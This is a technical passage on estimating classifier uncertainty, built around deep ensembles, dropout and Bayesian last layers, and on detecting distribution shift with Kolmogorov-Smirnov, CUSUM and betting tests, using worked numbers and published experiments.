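Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five copies of the model, while the benchmark in *probly* (2026) uses ten. They also tried training each copy on a random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the results got worse. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but adds that their advantage narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated.

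Five ensemble members give only a rough estimate of the variance. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of members, M, makes the estimate 20% too low on average, and dividing by M − 1 instead corrects this. Noise is a bigger problem than this bias. If the members' probabilities were normally distributed, the standard error of the corrected estimate would be about 71% of the true variance with five members and 47% with ten. Averaging the estimates over a batch of inputs reduces the noise only partly, because the same few members produce every estimate.

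The second method uses dropout and needs only one network. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's connections at each training step, so that the network doesn't come to rely on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off before release. If they leave it on, the same input gives a different output on every run, and the variance over, say, 50 runs serves as the predictive variance. Dietterich warns that this variance may understate epistemic uncertainty, and that the variance across differently seeded networks may overstate it, because some of that variance comes from chance in training.

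The third method, a Bayesian last layer, keeps the trained network and treats only its final weights as uncertain. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) uses the Laplace approximation, which is based on how sharply the training loss rises as the final weights move away from their trained values. A weight gets a small variance if the loss rises sharply and a larger one if the loss stays nearly flat, because many values would then fit the data about as well. The result is a normal distribution over the final weights, and each draw from it gives a slightly different classifier.

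For a two-class model, the raw score of an input then has a mean m and a variance v. Drawing scores and converting each into a probability gives the spread, and there is also a shortcut to the average probability:

p̄ ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

With m = 3, the probability is 0.953 when v = 0 and 0.804 when v = 9. The predicted class never changes, because dividing m by a positive number can't change its sign.

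Compared with running one ordinary network, the costs are roughly these:

| Method | Training | Storage | Work per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | 5 times | 5 times | 5 times |
| Dropout with 50 runs | about the same | the same | 50 times |
| Bayesian last layer | the same, plus one fit after training | slightly more | slightly more |

Training the five networks in parallel saves time but, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes, does not reduce total computation or storage. For a high-volume service, dropout may well require the most computation, since it adds work for every input. The Bayesian last layer requires the least, and an operator can add it to a finished classifier, but it does not account for uncertainty below the last layer.

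### Comparing only the named classes

Some monitors compare only the ensemble members' predicted classes, not their probabilities. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time. Every well-trained model assigns heads a probability of 0.51 and therefore predicts heads. The disagreement rate is zero, even though the prediction is wrong 49% of the time.

The predictive variance is zero as well, and rightly so, since the models have nothing more to learn about the coin. But the members' probabilities also provide the other part of the split, here 0.2499, and the named classes don't. The names are a poor guide to the variance too:

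| Two members' probabilities of heads | Named classes | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.51 | same | 0 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | different | 0.0001 |
| 0.55 and 0.99 | same | 0.0484 |

Comparing only the classes that different models predict amounts to rounding every probability to 0 or 1 first. This makes sense when a supplier's system returns only the predicted class, but an operator who has the probabilities should compare them unrounded.

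### Certainty far from the training data

Ideally, every measure of uncertainty would rise as inputs become less like the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that in ReLU networks, a very common type, the uncertainty implied by the maximum predicted probability falls instead. The units of a ReLU network pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The proof multiplies an input x by a growing factor α and follows the output.

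Each unit is either on or off. While the pattern of on and off units stays fixed, the raw scores are linear functions of the input. The finitely many patterns divide the input space into finitely many convex regions. Increasing α moves the input along a straight line, which can't return to a convex region after leaving it, so the input eventually stays in one region. There the score of class k is αcₖ + aₖ, with cₖ and aₖ fixed. Unless two classes tie for the largest cₖ, the class with the largest cₖ eventually has the highest score, and its lead over every other class grows linearly with α. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the top probability approaches 1.

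Suppose there are two classes and the lead is 0.5α. The confidence is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. Temperature scaling only delays this rise. With a temperature of 2, the confidence reaches 0.993 at α = 20 instead of at α = 10.

To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Real images have a fixed range of pixel values, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But when the researchers forced the scaled images back into that range, the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. Training the networks to be uncertain about noise cut this share to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% on a set of house-number photographs.

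The theorem is more directly relevant to data without a fixed range. Suppose that after a software update, payment amounts arrive in cents instead of euros, making one feature 100 times too large. The fraud classifier may become more confident about nearly every payment, in which case an alarm triggered by a drop in confidence won't go off.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) studies this case, in which a single feature grows without limit, and extends the result to ensembles. Each member divides the input space into its own regions, but the input eventually stays in one region of each member, and that member's probabilities settle at fixed values. Any quantity computed from those probabilities then settles too, including the maximum predicted probability, the predictive variance, the entropy and the mutual information. The proof assumes that in the final region every class score of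 every member changes with the growing feature. It doesn't cover categorical features.

Their title says that uncertainty estimation "fails", but the theorem proves something weaker for ensembles. It shows that, far enough out, the variance no longer depends on how strange the input is, though it could still settle at a high value. If three of five members end up certain of fraud and two certain of the opposite, the average is 0.6 and the predictive variance is 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25, and an alarm would go off. If all five end up certain of fraud, the average is 1 and the variance is 0. The variance therefore depends on whether the members happen to extrapolate in the same direction, which isn't unlikely when they share a design and a training set.

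There are three main replies. In the first, Kristiadi and colleagues show that a Bayesian last layer keeps the confidence of a two-class ReLU network below 1 however far the input moves. As the input grows, the mean and standard deviation of the raw score both grow with α, and their ratio stays bounded. Suppose the raw score in the earlier example has mean m = 3α and variance v = 9α². As α increases from 1, the ordinary network's confidence rises from 0.953 towards 1, while the Bayesian version's rises from 0.804 towards a limit of 0.83. An alarm that flags confidence below 0.70 would still miss this input. Assuming more uncertainty about the weights lowers the limit, but it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. For more than two classes, they offer experiments but no proof.

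A second reply is to build distance into the classifier. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network gives every class nearly the same probability when an input is far from all the training examples. This happens because its scores are sums of bumps centred on those examples, so far from them every score is close to zero. With ten classes and typical-looking constants (γ = 1 for the width of the bumps and 10 for their combined weight), every probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11 once the nearest training example is more than about 2.2 units away. A single model of this kind can therefore be used to detect an unfamiliar input without an ensemble. Hein and colleagues called getting the same guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem, and Ulmer and Cinà name distance-aware networks as a promising direction. These models still need a measure of distance that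 matches the task, and distance between raw pixels often doesn't.

The third reply is to make the ensemble's members differ more. On a small synthetic data set, Ulmer and Cinà found wide regions of constant uncertainty for an ordinary ensemble. These regions were less apparent for an "anchored" ensemble, whose training procedure encourages the members to differ. Different starting weights alone don't guarantee that members will compute different functions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that members trained on data with a network structure, such as road traffic, had different weights but computed nearly the same function. Their predictions stayed similar under covariate shift, even as their errors grew.

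### Mistakes that every member shares

Ensembles can also be wrong without any exotic input. Let q be the true probability of fraud. The members' average squared error is

E[(p − q)²] = Var(p) + (p̄ − q)².

Three models that predict probabilities of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 for the same class have a predictive variance of 0.0017. If the true probability q is 0.90, the squared difference between q and their mean prediction is 0.49. The variance then accounts for only about 0.3% of their average squared error, and a monitor that tracks variance would show the three models in close agreement even though all of them are far from q.

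Any error that all the members share goes into the second term. If the training labels contain a systematic mistake, every member learns it. If none of the inputs distinguishes phones from computers, every member can give emails from both the same confidence, and the variance then stays at zero even though the move to phones lowers accuracy, as in the earlier example. The variance doesn't reveal concept shift either, because members trained on the old labels still agree with one another.

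Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, list four sources of epistemic uncertainty: randomness in training, limited training data, a model family that can't represent the truth, and a difference between the training data and the data in deployment. An ensemble whose members differ only in their random seeds directly measures the first. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) compared the first two and concluded that randomness in training seems to be the larger. That makes it less worrying that seed ensembles miss some of the sampling error, but it has no bearing on the other two sources, which worry operators most.

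Calibrating the members doesn't remove the problem. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give the example of a fully calibrated language model that ignores the text before it and gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency. An ensemble of such models would have no predictive variance.

Without calibration, the split is unreliable. For the payment with half the members at 0.05 and half at 0.95, raising every member's temperature from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities to 0.19 and 0.81. The average is still 0.5, but the predictive variance falls from 0.2025 to 0.098, and the average of p(1 − p) rises from 0.0475 to 0.152. The share of the total attributed to disagreement therefore drops from 81% to 39%. Both parts are calculated from the members' full predictive distributions, so neither can be more reliable than those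 distributions.

### Why larger models disagree less

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, noticed that averaging can make disagreement disappear. If independent members are divided into groups of M and each group's probabilities are averaged, the variance between groups is 1/M of the variance between members. With groups of ten, a variance of 0.2025 falls to about 0.02. Kirsch confirmed the effect by sorting 24 image classifiers into groups of different sizes. Larger groups disagreed less about images from outside the training distribution.

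Kirsch suggests that a wide network behaves like a group of models, because its layers average over many units. In his tests on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less while their accuracy stayed about the same, though he concedes that there could be other explanations. Disagreement was still useful for ranking inputs, and the wider networks were slightly better at distinguishing digits from pictures of clothing, even though the gap between the scores for the two had narrowed. An operator who replaces a classifier with a larger one should therefore choose a new variance threshold, because the variance might never reach the old one.

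Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the same decline in language models, which choose each next word or word fragment from a fixed list. They compared 72 sets of public models and 35 settings of small models they trained themselves. Instead of variance, they used a closely related quantity, the amount by which pooling the members' predictions lowers the average penalty. This quantity fell in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ was between about 0.08 and 0.20.

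The part of the error that pooling doesn't remove fell faster than disagreement as models grew. In one family trained on web text, the exponents were 0.162 for disagreement and 0.240 for the remaining error, so making a model ten times larger would reduce disagreement by about 31% and the remaining error by about 42%. Disagreement therefore makes up a larger share of the error in larger models, even though the total error is smaller. This conclusion depends on an estimate of how predictable text is in principle, which nobody knows exactly, so the researchers repeated the calculation for a range of values. They also estimated the error with a reference model and found similar trends.

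Kirsch is right that the spread shrinks as models grow, but ensembles of large models aren't necessarily less informative. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found more disagreement on specialised material, such as chess games and chemical formulas, and a slower decline in disagreement on words that are hard to predict, both of which a monitor needs. Beyond a moderate amount of training data, adding more hardly changed the disagreement, which fits less well with the idea that epistemic uncertainty is what more data would remove.

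Training a large model five times takes a lot of compute, so developers look for shortcuts. Dietterich lists as an open question whether LoRA, which adjusts a trained model by adding a small set of new weights, could replace full ensemble training. LoRA members that all start from one finished model share nearly all their training, and the results of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that this would make them disagree less. They found that disagreement between members fell predictably as the members shared more of their early training before branching off.

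### Whether the two parts can be separated

The two payments at the start of this section have the same total uncertainty, but it is split in opposite ways between the aleatoric and epistemic parts. Real ensembles may rarely produce such clear differences. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites an ensemble trained on ImageNet for which the two parts were almost perfectly correlated. It also cites evidence that the aleatoric part detects unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic part, which is supposed to be the one suited to that task. If these findings held generally, the predictive variance would add very little information beyond the confidence of the averaged output.

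Other systems differ in how closely epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are related. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the rank correlation between the two reached 91% for one model, but they diverged more on difficult cases. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports correlations below 0.09 in a system that tracks objects in video. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) takes the epistemic part from an ensemble's variance and learns the aleatoric part separately. In that system, the epistemic part tracked the model's errors and the aleatoric part tracked ambiguity in the data.

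Some of this conflict probably comes from the arithmetic. The two parts add up to p̄(1 − p̄), so the predictive variance can't exceed that amount. When the average is 0.99, the total is only 0.0099, so both parts are small. Most inputs to a good classifier are easy, so a correlation over all inputs mainly reflects that both parts are small on easy inputs and larger on hard ones. For monitoring, it matters whether the parts differ among low-confidence inputs, as they seem to in the wildfire data. Methods that estimate each part from a different source avoid this arithmetic link, but a low correlation doesn't prove that either estimate measures what its name suggests.

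A lack of data can also be mistaken for noise. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) compared noise estimates from an ensemble trained on a full data set of about 1.2 million observations with estimates from models trained on 1% of it, and showed how too little data can distort the aleatoric estimate. An operator who trusted the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty might then wrongly conclude that collecting more data was pointless.

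*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also raises a conceptual objection. It argues that the additive formula has given the two terms several meanings that don't coincide, and it rejects as misleading the common claim that only epistemic uncertainty rises far from the training data. Haußmann and colleagues add that the boundary between the two often depends on the model. An email containing only "it still hasn't worked" is ambiguous to a classifier that reads the text alone, however many similar emails it is trained on. If the classifier also received the customer's order history, its prediction that the email is about a fault might carry no uncertainty.

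## Experiments on alarms for a change in confidence

A confidence alarm needs only one classifier and a record of its confidences from a period when it worked as expected, but it is hard to tell a real change from ordinary variation. Sun and Lampert (2019), in *KS(conf)*, tested such an alarm on five image classifiers by giving them pictures of unfamiliar animals, frozen pictures and the output of faulty cameras. They wanted an alarm that works with any finished classifier, including a commercial one that returns only an answer and a confidence, without anyone having to predict what will go wrong.

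### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on confidences

The test compares the whole distribution of confidences in a batch with the stored one. It has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on n inputs from normal operation and sort their confidences. This step needs no labels.
2. Convert each new confidence into a quantile, which is roughly the share of stored confidences below it. The k-th smallest stored confidence has quantile k/(n + 1), and values in between follow by linear interpolation.
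3. Sort the quantiles of a batch of m inputs, u₁ ≤ … ≤ uₘ, and compute the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, KS = maxₖ max(uₖ − (k−1)/m, k/m − uₖ).
4. Raise an alarm if KS exceeds θ ≈ √(ln(2/α)/(2m)), where α is the chosen false alarm rate.

If nothing has changed, about 10% of new confidences fall among the lowest 10% of stored ones, and likewise for every other percentage, so the quantiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. KS is the largest gap, at any point in that range, between the share of the batch's quantiles below the point and the share expected if nothing has changed.

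For 1,000 emails and a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is √(5.298/2,000) ≈ 0.051. Suppose 10% of the stored emails had a confidence below 0.60. If 160 of today's 1,000 emails fall below 0.60, the gap at that point is 0.06, and the alarm goes off whatever the other confidences are. For a batch of 100 emails the threshold is 0.16, so 16 emails below 0.60 would not be enough to set off the alarm.

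The threshold doesn't depend on the shape of the confidence distribution, so the test works for an overconfident classifier as well as for a calibrated one. A correction that changes the confidences but keeps their order leaves KS unchanged if the operator applies it to the stored confidences too. Otherwise the correction alone may set off the alarm.

The formula treats the stored distribution as exact, which is reasonable with 50,000 stored confidences and a batch of 1,000. With only 500 stored confidences, the operator should use the two-sample version of the test, whose threshold is √(ln(2/α)(n + m)/(2nm)) ≈ 0.089. Keeping the threshold at 0.051 would cause many more false alarms than intended.

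### Why one confidence is not enough

Sun and Lampert first tried to recognise unfamiliar pictures one at a time. This worked badly because the detection rate of an alarm based on a single confidence can't exceed its false alarm rate by more than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of confidence. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of values. The alarm flags one such set, for example everything below 0.70, and the probability of that set is the detection rate under the new distribution and the false alarm rate under the old one.

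For pictures of ten kinds of animal that were not among the training classes, Sun and Lampert estimated this distance at less than 0.2 for all five networks. An alarm with a false alarm rate of 1% would therefore detect at most 21% of these pictures. They also give an upper limit of ½(1 + 2d − d²) for the AUROC of a threshold on confidence, where d is the distance. For d = 0.2 the limit is 0.68, and the networks reached between 0.54 and 0.64.

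The first bound is stated for any test on a single input, but it uses the measured distance between distributions of confidence, so it covers only tests that use the confidence alone. A test that also used the image or the smaller predicted probabilities might do better.

An alarm that is nearly useless for judging one picture can still detect a change across a large batch. Suppose such an alarm flags 40% of familiar pictures and 60% of unfamiliar ones. Among 1,000 independent pictures, it would flag about 400 if all were familiar and about 600 if none were, with a standard deviation of about 15 in either case. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that larger windows also made changes easier to detect in satellite images.

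### New animals and frozen pictures

The five networks were trained to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and their error rates on ImageNet ranged from 17.5% to 48.4%. Sun and Lampert stored the confidences for 50,000 ImageNet pictures and used 100,000 others to represent unchanged conditions. For changed conditions they used 7,913 photographs of the ten new animals, 3,456 video frames, and batches of copies of a single picture, such as a frozen camera would produce.

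They compared their test with simpler alarms. One goes off when the average confidence of a batch is too low, and another when it is either too low or too high. They set the thresholds of both by repeatedly drawing batches from the stored confidences. The table gives the detection rate for batches of 1,000 at a false alarm rate of 1%, averaged over the five networks:

| Changed input | Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | Average too low | Average too low or too high |
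|---|---|---|---|
| All ten new animals, mixed | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Video frames | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bobcats only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Seals only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Sheep only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Blue whales only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| One ImageNet picture, repeated | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.96 |

The alarm for a low average worked almost perfectly on the mixture of animals, but when each animal was tested separately, it failed completely on four of the ten. A developer who tested it only on the mixture would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

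The one-sided average failed on bobcats because the networks were more confident about them than about familiar pictures. The networks may have been naming close relatives, since ImageNet has classes for the lynx, the ram, the sea lion and the grey whale, but Sun and Lampert don't test this explanation. For blue whales, the confidences differed less from the usual ones, and the results depended on the network. The two-sided average did at least as well as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the most accurate network, NASNetAlarge, but failed completely on VGG19.

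The advantage of comparing whole distributions is clearest when the camera freezes on one picture. The average confidence can be normal if that picture is of ordinary difficulty. But every input in the batch then has the same quantile u, so the KS statistic is the larger of u and 1 − u, which is at least 0.5 for any picture. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is already below 0.5 for a batch of ten inputs. Sun and Lampert report reliable detection from batches of about 30.

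When confidence really had dropped, the one-sided average did about as well as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on small batches, or slightly better. The batch size needed ranged from 50 to 100 for the video frames to between 1,000 and 5,000 for the mixed animals.

The researchers also checked whether each alarm kept to its intended false alarm rate. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the averages with resampled thresholds kept to theirs. An average whose threshold came from a normal approximation gave too many false alarms, especially in small batches. A chi-squared test, which compares how often the classifier gives each answer with how often it did before, also gave too many. A common rule for this test is to have at least five expected cases per class, but 1,000 pictures spread over 1,000 classes provide about one.

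### Camera faults

Sun and Lampert then altered the familiar pictures to imitate a failing camera, and looked for the smallest batch size at which their test detected every one of 10,000 batches. One would expect worse damage to be easier to detect. For NASNetAlarge, this was true only up to a point:

| Pixels replaced by black or white | AUROC for a single picture | Batch needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.54 | 5,000 |
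| 20% | 0.67 | 300 |
| 60% | 0.88 | 30 |
| 80% | 0.55 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 0.58 | 50 |

At 80% noise, the confidences were similar to those for undamaged pictures. At 100%, when the pictures were only random black and white dots, the average confidence was even higher. The network labeled every such picture "window screen". This is understandable because a window screen is a fine mesh, but it is a serious error for a camera that is supposed to be pointed at something else.

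Blur had a similar but milder effect on another network, ResNet50. The AUROC for detecting a single blurred picture rose to 0.93 at a blur strength of 6, then fell to 0.88 at a strength of 10 because some very blurred pictures again received high confidence. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test could still detect the blur from a batch of 30 pictures, so the drop matters mainly to an operator who checks pictures one by one.

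Some changes had little or no effect on the confidences. The alarms did not detect the weakest sensor noise or left-to-right flips for any network, even in batches of 10,000 pictures. Detecting a swap of the red and blue colour channels took batches of 300 to 3,000.

NASNetAlarge generally reacted least to the faults. An unchanged confidence could mean that a network still recognises the pictures or that it is confidently wrong. Sun and Lampert used no labels, so their experiments can't distinguish the two. An operator who switches to a more accurate classifier might be less able to monitor it. The operator should repeat tests like these on the new classifier, since the five networks reacted so differently to the same faults.

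### Looking for a drop or for any change

Operators usually worry about falling confidence, so an alarm that responds only to a fall seems natural. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes the one-sided form of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses only the gaps in one direction between the cumulative distribution functions. Sun and Lampert suggest that an asymmetric version of their test might work with smaller batches.

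The one-sided threshold is approximately √(ln(1/α)/(2m)), or 0.048 instead of 0.051 for 1,000 inputs at 1%, so the same gap would set off the alarm with a batch only about 13% smaller. The operator would also no longer detect cases like the bobcats, where the confidences moved upwards. A one-sided test therefore seems worthwhile only if labels or inputs are very scarce.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) uses a simulation to show how a one-sided alarm can fail. The classifiers estimate the probability that a prompt to a chatbot is harmful. One alarm responded only to unusually low scores, but the new prompts mostly had higher scores, so it never reached a useful detection rate, even when 30% of the prompts were new.

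In *From Activity Recognition to Shift Detection*, Cotti, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that recognises twelve activities, such as walking and sitting, from the way a person's body disturbs Wi-Fi signals. They compared the uncertainty of each new input with that of training examples given the same label, and treated both unusually high and low values as suspicious. Separate references for each label make sense because some activities are harder to recognise than others, so a level of uncertainty that is normal for one may be unusual for another.

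The researchers then changed the receiver's position, the person, the recording session or the room. With about 5% false alarms, entropy calculated from ordinary softmax probabilities detected 22.5% of the changed inputs, while evidential uncertainty detected 82.5%. To measure evidential uncertainty, they trained the classifier to output an amount of evidence for each class. It can therefore give little evidence for every class, whereas softmax probabilities must sum to one.

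Even similar changes gave very different results. Moving the receiver to one position produced an AUROC of 0.918 for softmax entropy, and moving it to another produced 0.327. An AUROC below 0.5 means the changed inputs tended to look more typical than the unchanged ones, so lowering the threshold wouldn't have produced a useful alarm. A batch test might still have detected the change if the entropies had bunched near the middle of their usual range.

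### Testing every entry of the output

The maximum predicted probability does not show which class the classifier predicted. For a two-class safety classifier, a harmless prompt with a 3% probability of harm and a harmful prompt with a 97% probability both have a confidence of 0.97. If the traffic changed from harmless to harmful prompts, the confidence might hardly move, although the probability of harm would rise sharply. Leong monitored the probability of harm, which could detect such a change.

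Black box shift detection, which Lipton and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses a classifier's outputs to detect changes in how common the classes are. Suppose a classifier answers "billing" for 90% of billing emails and 20% of other emails. If a share b of all emails is about billing, the share of "billing" answers is 0.2 + 0.7b, so any change in b changes that share. The method would fail if the classifier answered "billing" equally often for both kinds of email. In general, it requires an invertible confusion matrix, the table of how often each true class receives each answer, and it assumes that the distribution of inputs within each class has not changed.

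In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) extended the idea from the answers to the full predictive distribution. They ran a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the predicted probability of each of the K classes and raised an alarm if any test was significant at α/K. Dividing α by K, known as the Bonferroni correction, keeps the total false alarm rate at or below α even if the tests are related. With ten classes and α = 5%, each test has a significance threshold of 0.5%.

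They tried this on handwritten digits and small photographs. Some changes affected all inputs and others only a tenth of them. The detection rates for four kinds of change were:

| Change | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Strong rotation, displacement and zoom | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Examples of one class removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |

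With 1,000 inputs, separate tests on the full distribution detected 70% of the changes that Rabanser and colleagues tried. Testing the predicted classes alone detected 46%, testing the raw pixels detected 54%, and a single joint test on the full distribution detected 50%. Across all the ways of summarising the inputs that they tried, though, separate tests did about as well as joint ones, which surprised them because the Bonferroni correction for separate tests is so strict.

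The corrected threshold rises slowly as the number of classes grows. For 1,000 classes and a total false alarm rate of 1%, each test has a false alarm rate of 0.001%, and the threshold for a batch of 1,000 rises from 0.051 to 0.078. Rabanser and colleagues showed that the full distribution is more useful than the named classes for detecting a broad range of changes. They didn't test the maximum probability alone, so their results don't show how much the other entries add to it.

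The predicted classes can still be a better signal than the maximum probability for a particular change. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) monitored two language models that choose from fixed lists of options. When the correct answers became very unequal in frequency, an alarm on the maximum probability detected none of the changes. A chi-squared test on the chosen answers in a window of 50 detected 95% of these changes for the smaller model and 99% for the larger one, after about 36 new items. The test worked here, unlike in the ImageNet experiments, because the news task has only four classes.

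None of these tests can detect a change that leaves the classifier's outputs as they were, which can happen when customers move from computers to phones. Monitoring both the confidences and the predicted classes makes sense because each can show changes that the other misses, but the classifier may no longer be accurate even if neither triggers an alarm.

### The cost of testing every hour

A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low for one batch. An operator who tests a new batch every hour runs 24 tests a day, and if the batches are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

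1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21% a day.

The chance of at least one false alarm in a week is 82%, and the operator should expect about 88 false alarms in a year. Sun and Lampert cite research on alarms in other fields which found that people ignore alarms or switch them off when too many are false.

Lowering the false-alarm rate for each test to about 0.04% brings the daily chance of a false alarm back to 1%. For batches of 1,000, this raises the threshold from 0.051 to 0.065, so detecting the same gap as before requires a batch about 60% larger. That increase is modest for a busy service. The operator could also wait for two alarms in a row, but this adds an hour's delay. Neither change helps if the inputs follow a daily pattern. If customers report more faults at night, the operator needs a separate reference for the night, or the alarm may go off every evening.

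The calculation also changes if the batches overlap. Leong tested a sliding window of the last 100 or 200 prompts after each new prompt, so neighbouring windows were almost identical. Leong simulated 50 unchanged streams, recorded the largest KS value in each and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values. This accounts for the overlap and for the number of tests in one stream.

Leong tried the method on four safety classifiers and five kinds of changed prompt, for a total of 800 runs. Every run eventually produced an alarm. In 68 runs the alarm went off before the change, and in 45 it also went off in a matching stream without a change. Seven runs had both problems, so 694 runs (86.8%) succeeded. With a window of 100, the alarm took about 40 prompts on average to detect the change.

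The false alarm rate ranged from 2% to 9.5% across the classifiers. Some of this spread could come from the thresholds, since each is the 97th percentile of only 50 values and so depends on the two or three largest. The rates also apply to streams of only 500 prompts. A large chatbot service might handle that many in seconds, so its operator would have to simulate much longer streams or get many false alarms.

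Video frames raise a similar problem, because each frame resembles the last. Sun and Lampert warn that their formula doesn't apply to dependent inputs. A thousand frames of the same street may contain little more information than a few dozen separate photographs, and an operator who treats them as independent will set the threshold too low.

### Control charts and betting tests

Factories have long used control charts to decide when a measured quantity has changed. The simplest, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when one measurement is more than three standard deviations from its usual level. A CUSUM chart instead adds up small deviations over time. For a fall in average confidence, it computes

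Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (μ − aₜ)/σ − k),

where aₜ is the average confidence on day t, μ its usual level and σ its usual standard deviation. The constant k is an allowance for ordinary variation, and the alarm goes off when Cₜ exceeds a limit h. On normal days the allowance pulls the sum back towards zero. After a lasting fall, the sum keeps growing.

Suppose the average confidence is usually 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.01 from day to day. For independent, normally distributed daily averages, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, the average waits until an alarm for low confidence are roughly:

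| New average confidence | Shewhart chart | CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 (no change) | 740 days | 930 days |
| 0.91 | 44 days | 10 days |
| 0.90 | 6 days | 4 days |
| 0.88 | 1 day | 2 days |

The Shewhart chart detects a sudden large drop slightly faster than the CUSUM chart, which detects a small, lasting drop much faster. Running both takes little computation, but the operator then has to allow for false alarms from each.

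Saeed and colleagues applied CUSUM to the maximum probability of each answer, setting the limit so that at most 5% of simulated streams with no change would cause an alarm. When all the new questions came from an unfamiliar subject area, CUSUM detected 98% of the changes for the smaller model, after an average of 6 items, and 97% for the larger, after an average of 22. When only half the new questions were unfamiliar, the detection rate was 99% for the smaller model but fell to 83% for the larger.

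The same chart applied to entropy detected only 33% of the changes for the smaller model and 6% for the larger. The difference between the two measures is surprisingly large, since both summarize the same probabilities. It is possibly because Saeed and colleagues divide entropy by its maximum for the number of options, which lowers the measured uncertainty when there are many options.

Leong compared CUSUM with the sliding Kolmogorov-Smirnov test when only a small share of the prompts was new. CUSUM reached a detection rate of at least 80% when 4% of the prompts were new, while the sliding test needed 20%. At 4%, CUSUM took about 930 prompts to detect the change. The comparison somewhat favors CUSUM, because Leong started every detector exactly when the change began and drew the scores from an artificial distribution. Still, one would expect CUSUM to be better at detecting small lasting changes,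 since the sliding test uses only the last 100 prompts.

Betting tests, another kind of sequential test, can limit the chance of a false alarm however long the monitoring lasts. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets before each input that the classifier's confidence will be below its usual average μ. It then multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(μ − s), where s is the observed confidence and λ is the size of the bet. With μ = 0.92 and λ = 5, a confidence of 0.55 multiplies the wealth by 2.85, and a confidence of 0.99 multiplies it by 0.65.

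If the average hasn't changed, the bet is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. An operator who waits for a wealth of 100 before raising an alarm therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system.

This guarantee requires the exact usual average, given everything observed so far, but operators have only an estimate. If the true average were 0.91 and the operator used 0.92, the expected wealth would grow by 5% with each input even though nothing had changed. Leong estimated the average from 500 scores, so doesn't claim the full guarantee.

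Leong also tried a related test, the scan martingale, which checks for unusual scores in both directions and restarts its bets regularly. Its false alarm rate was at most 1% on each of the four classifiers without separate tuning, but it was less sensitive for some of them. For the safety classifier Llama Guard, it detected 13% of changes in which a fifth of the prompts were new, compared with 97% for the sliding Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

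### Changes that do no harm

All these alarms test for a difference, which may not reduce accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs from the other. Their tests detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. They also found a difference between the original training and test sets of the MNIST digits, which researchers had treated as random samples from the same source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but this didn't make the classifier less accurate either.

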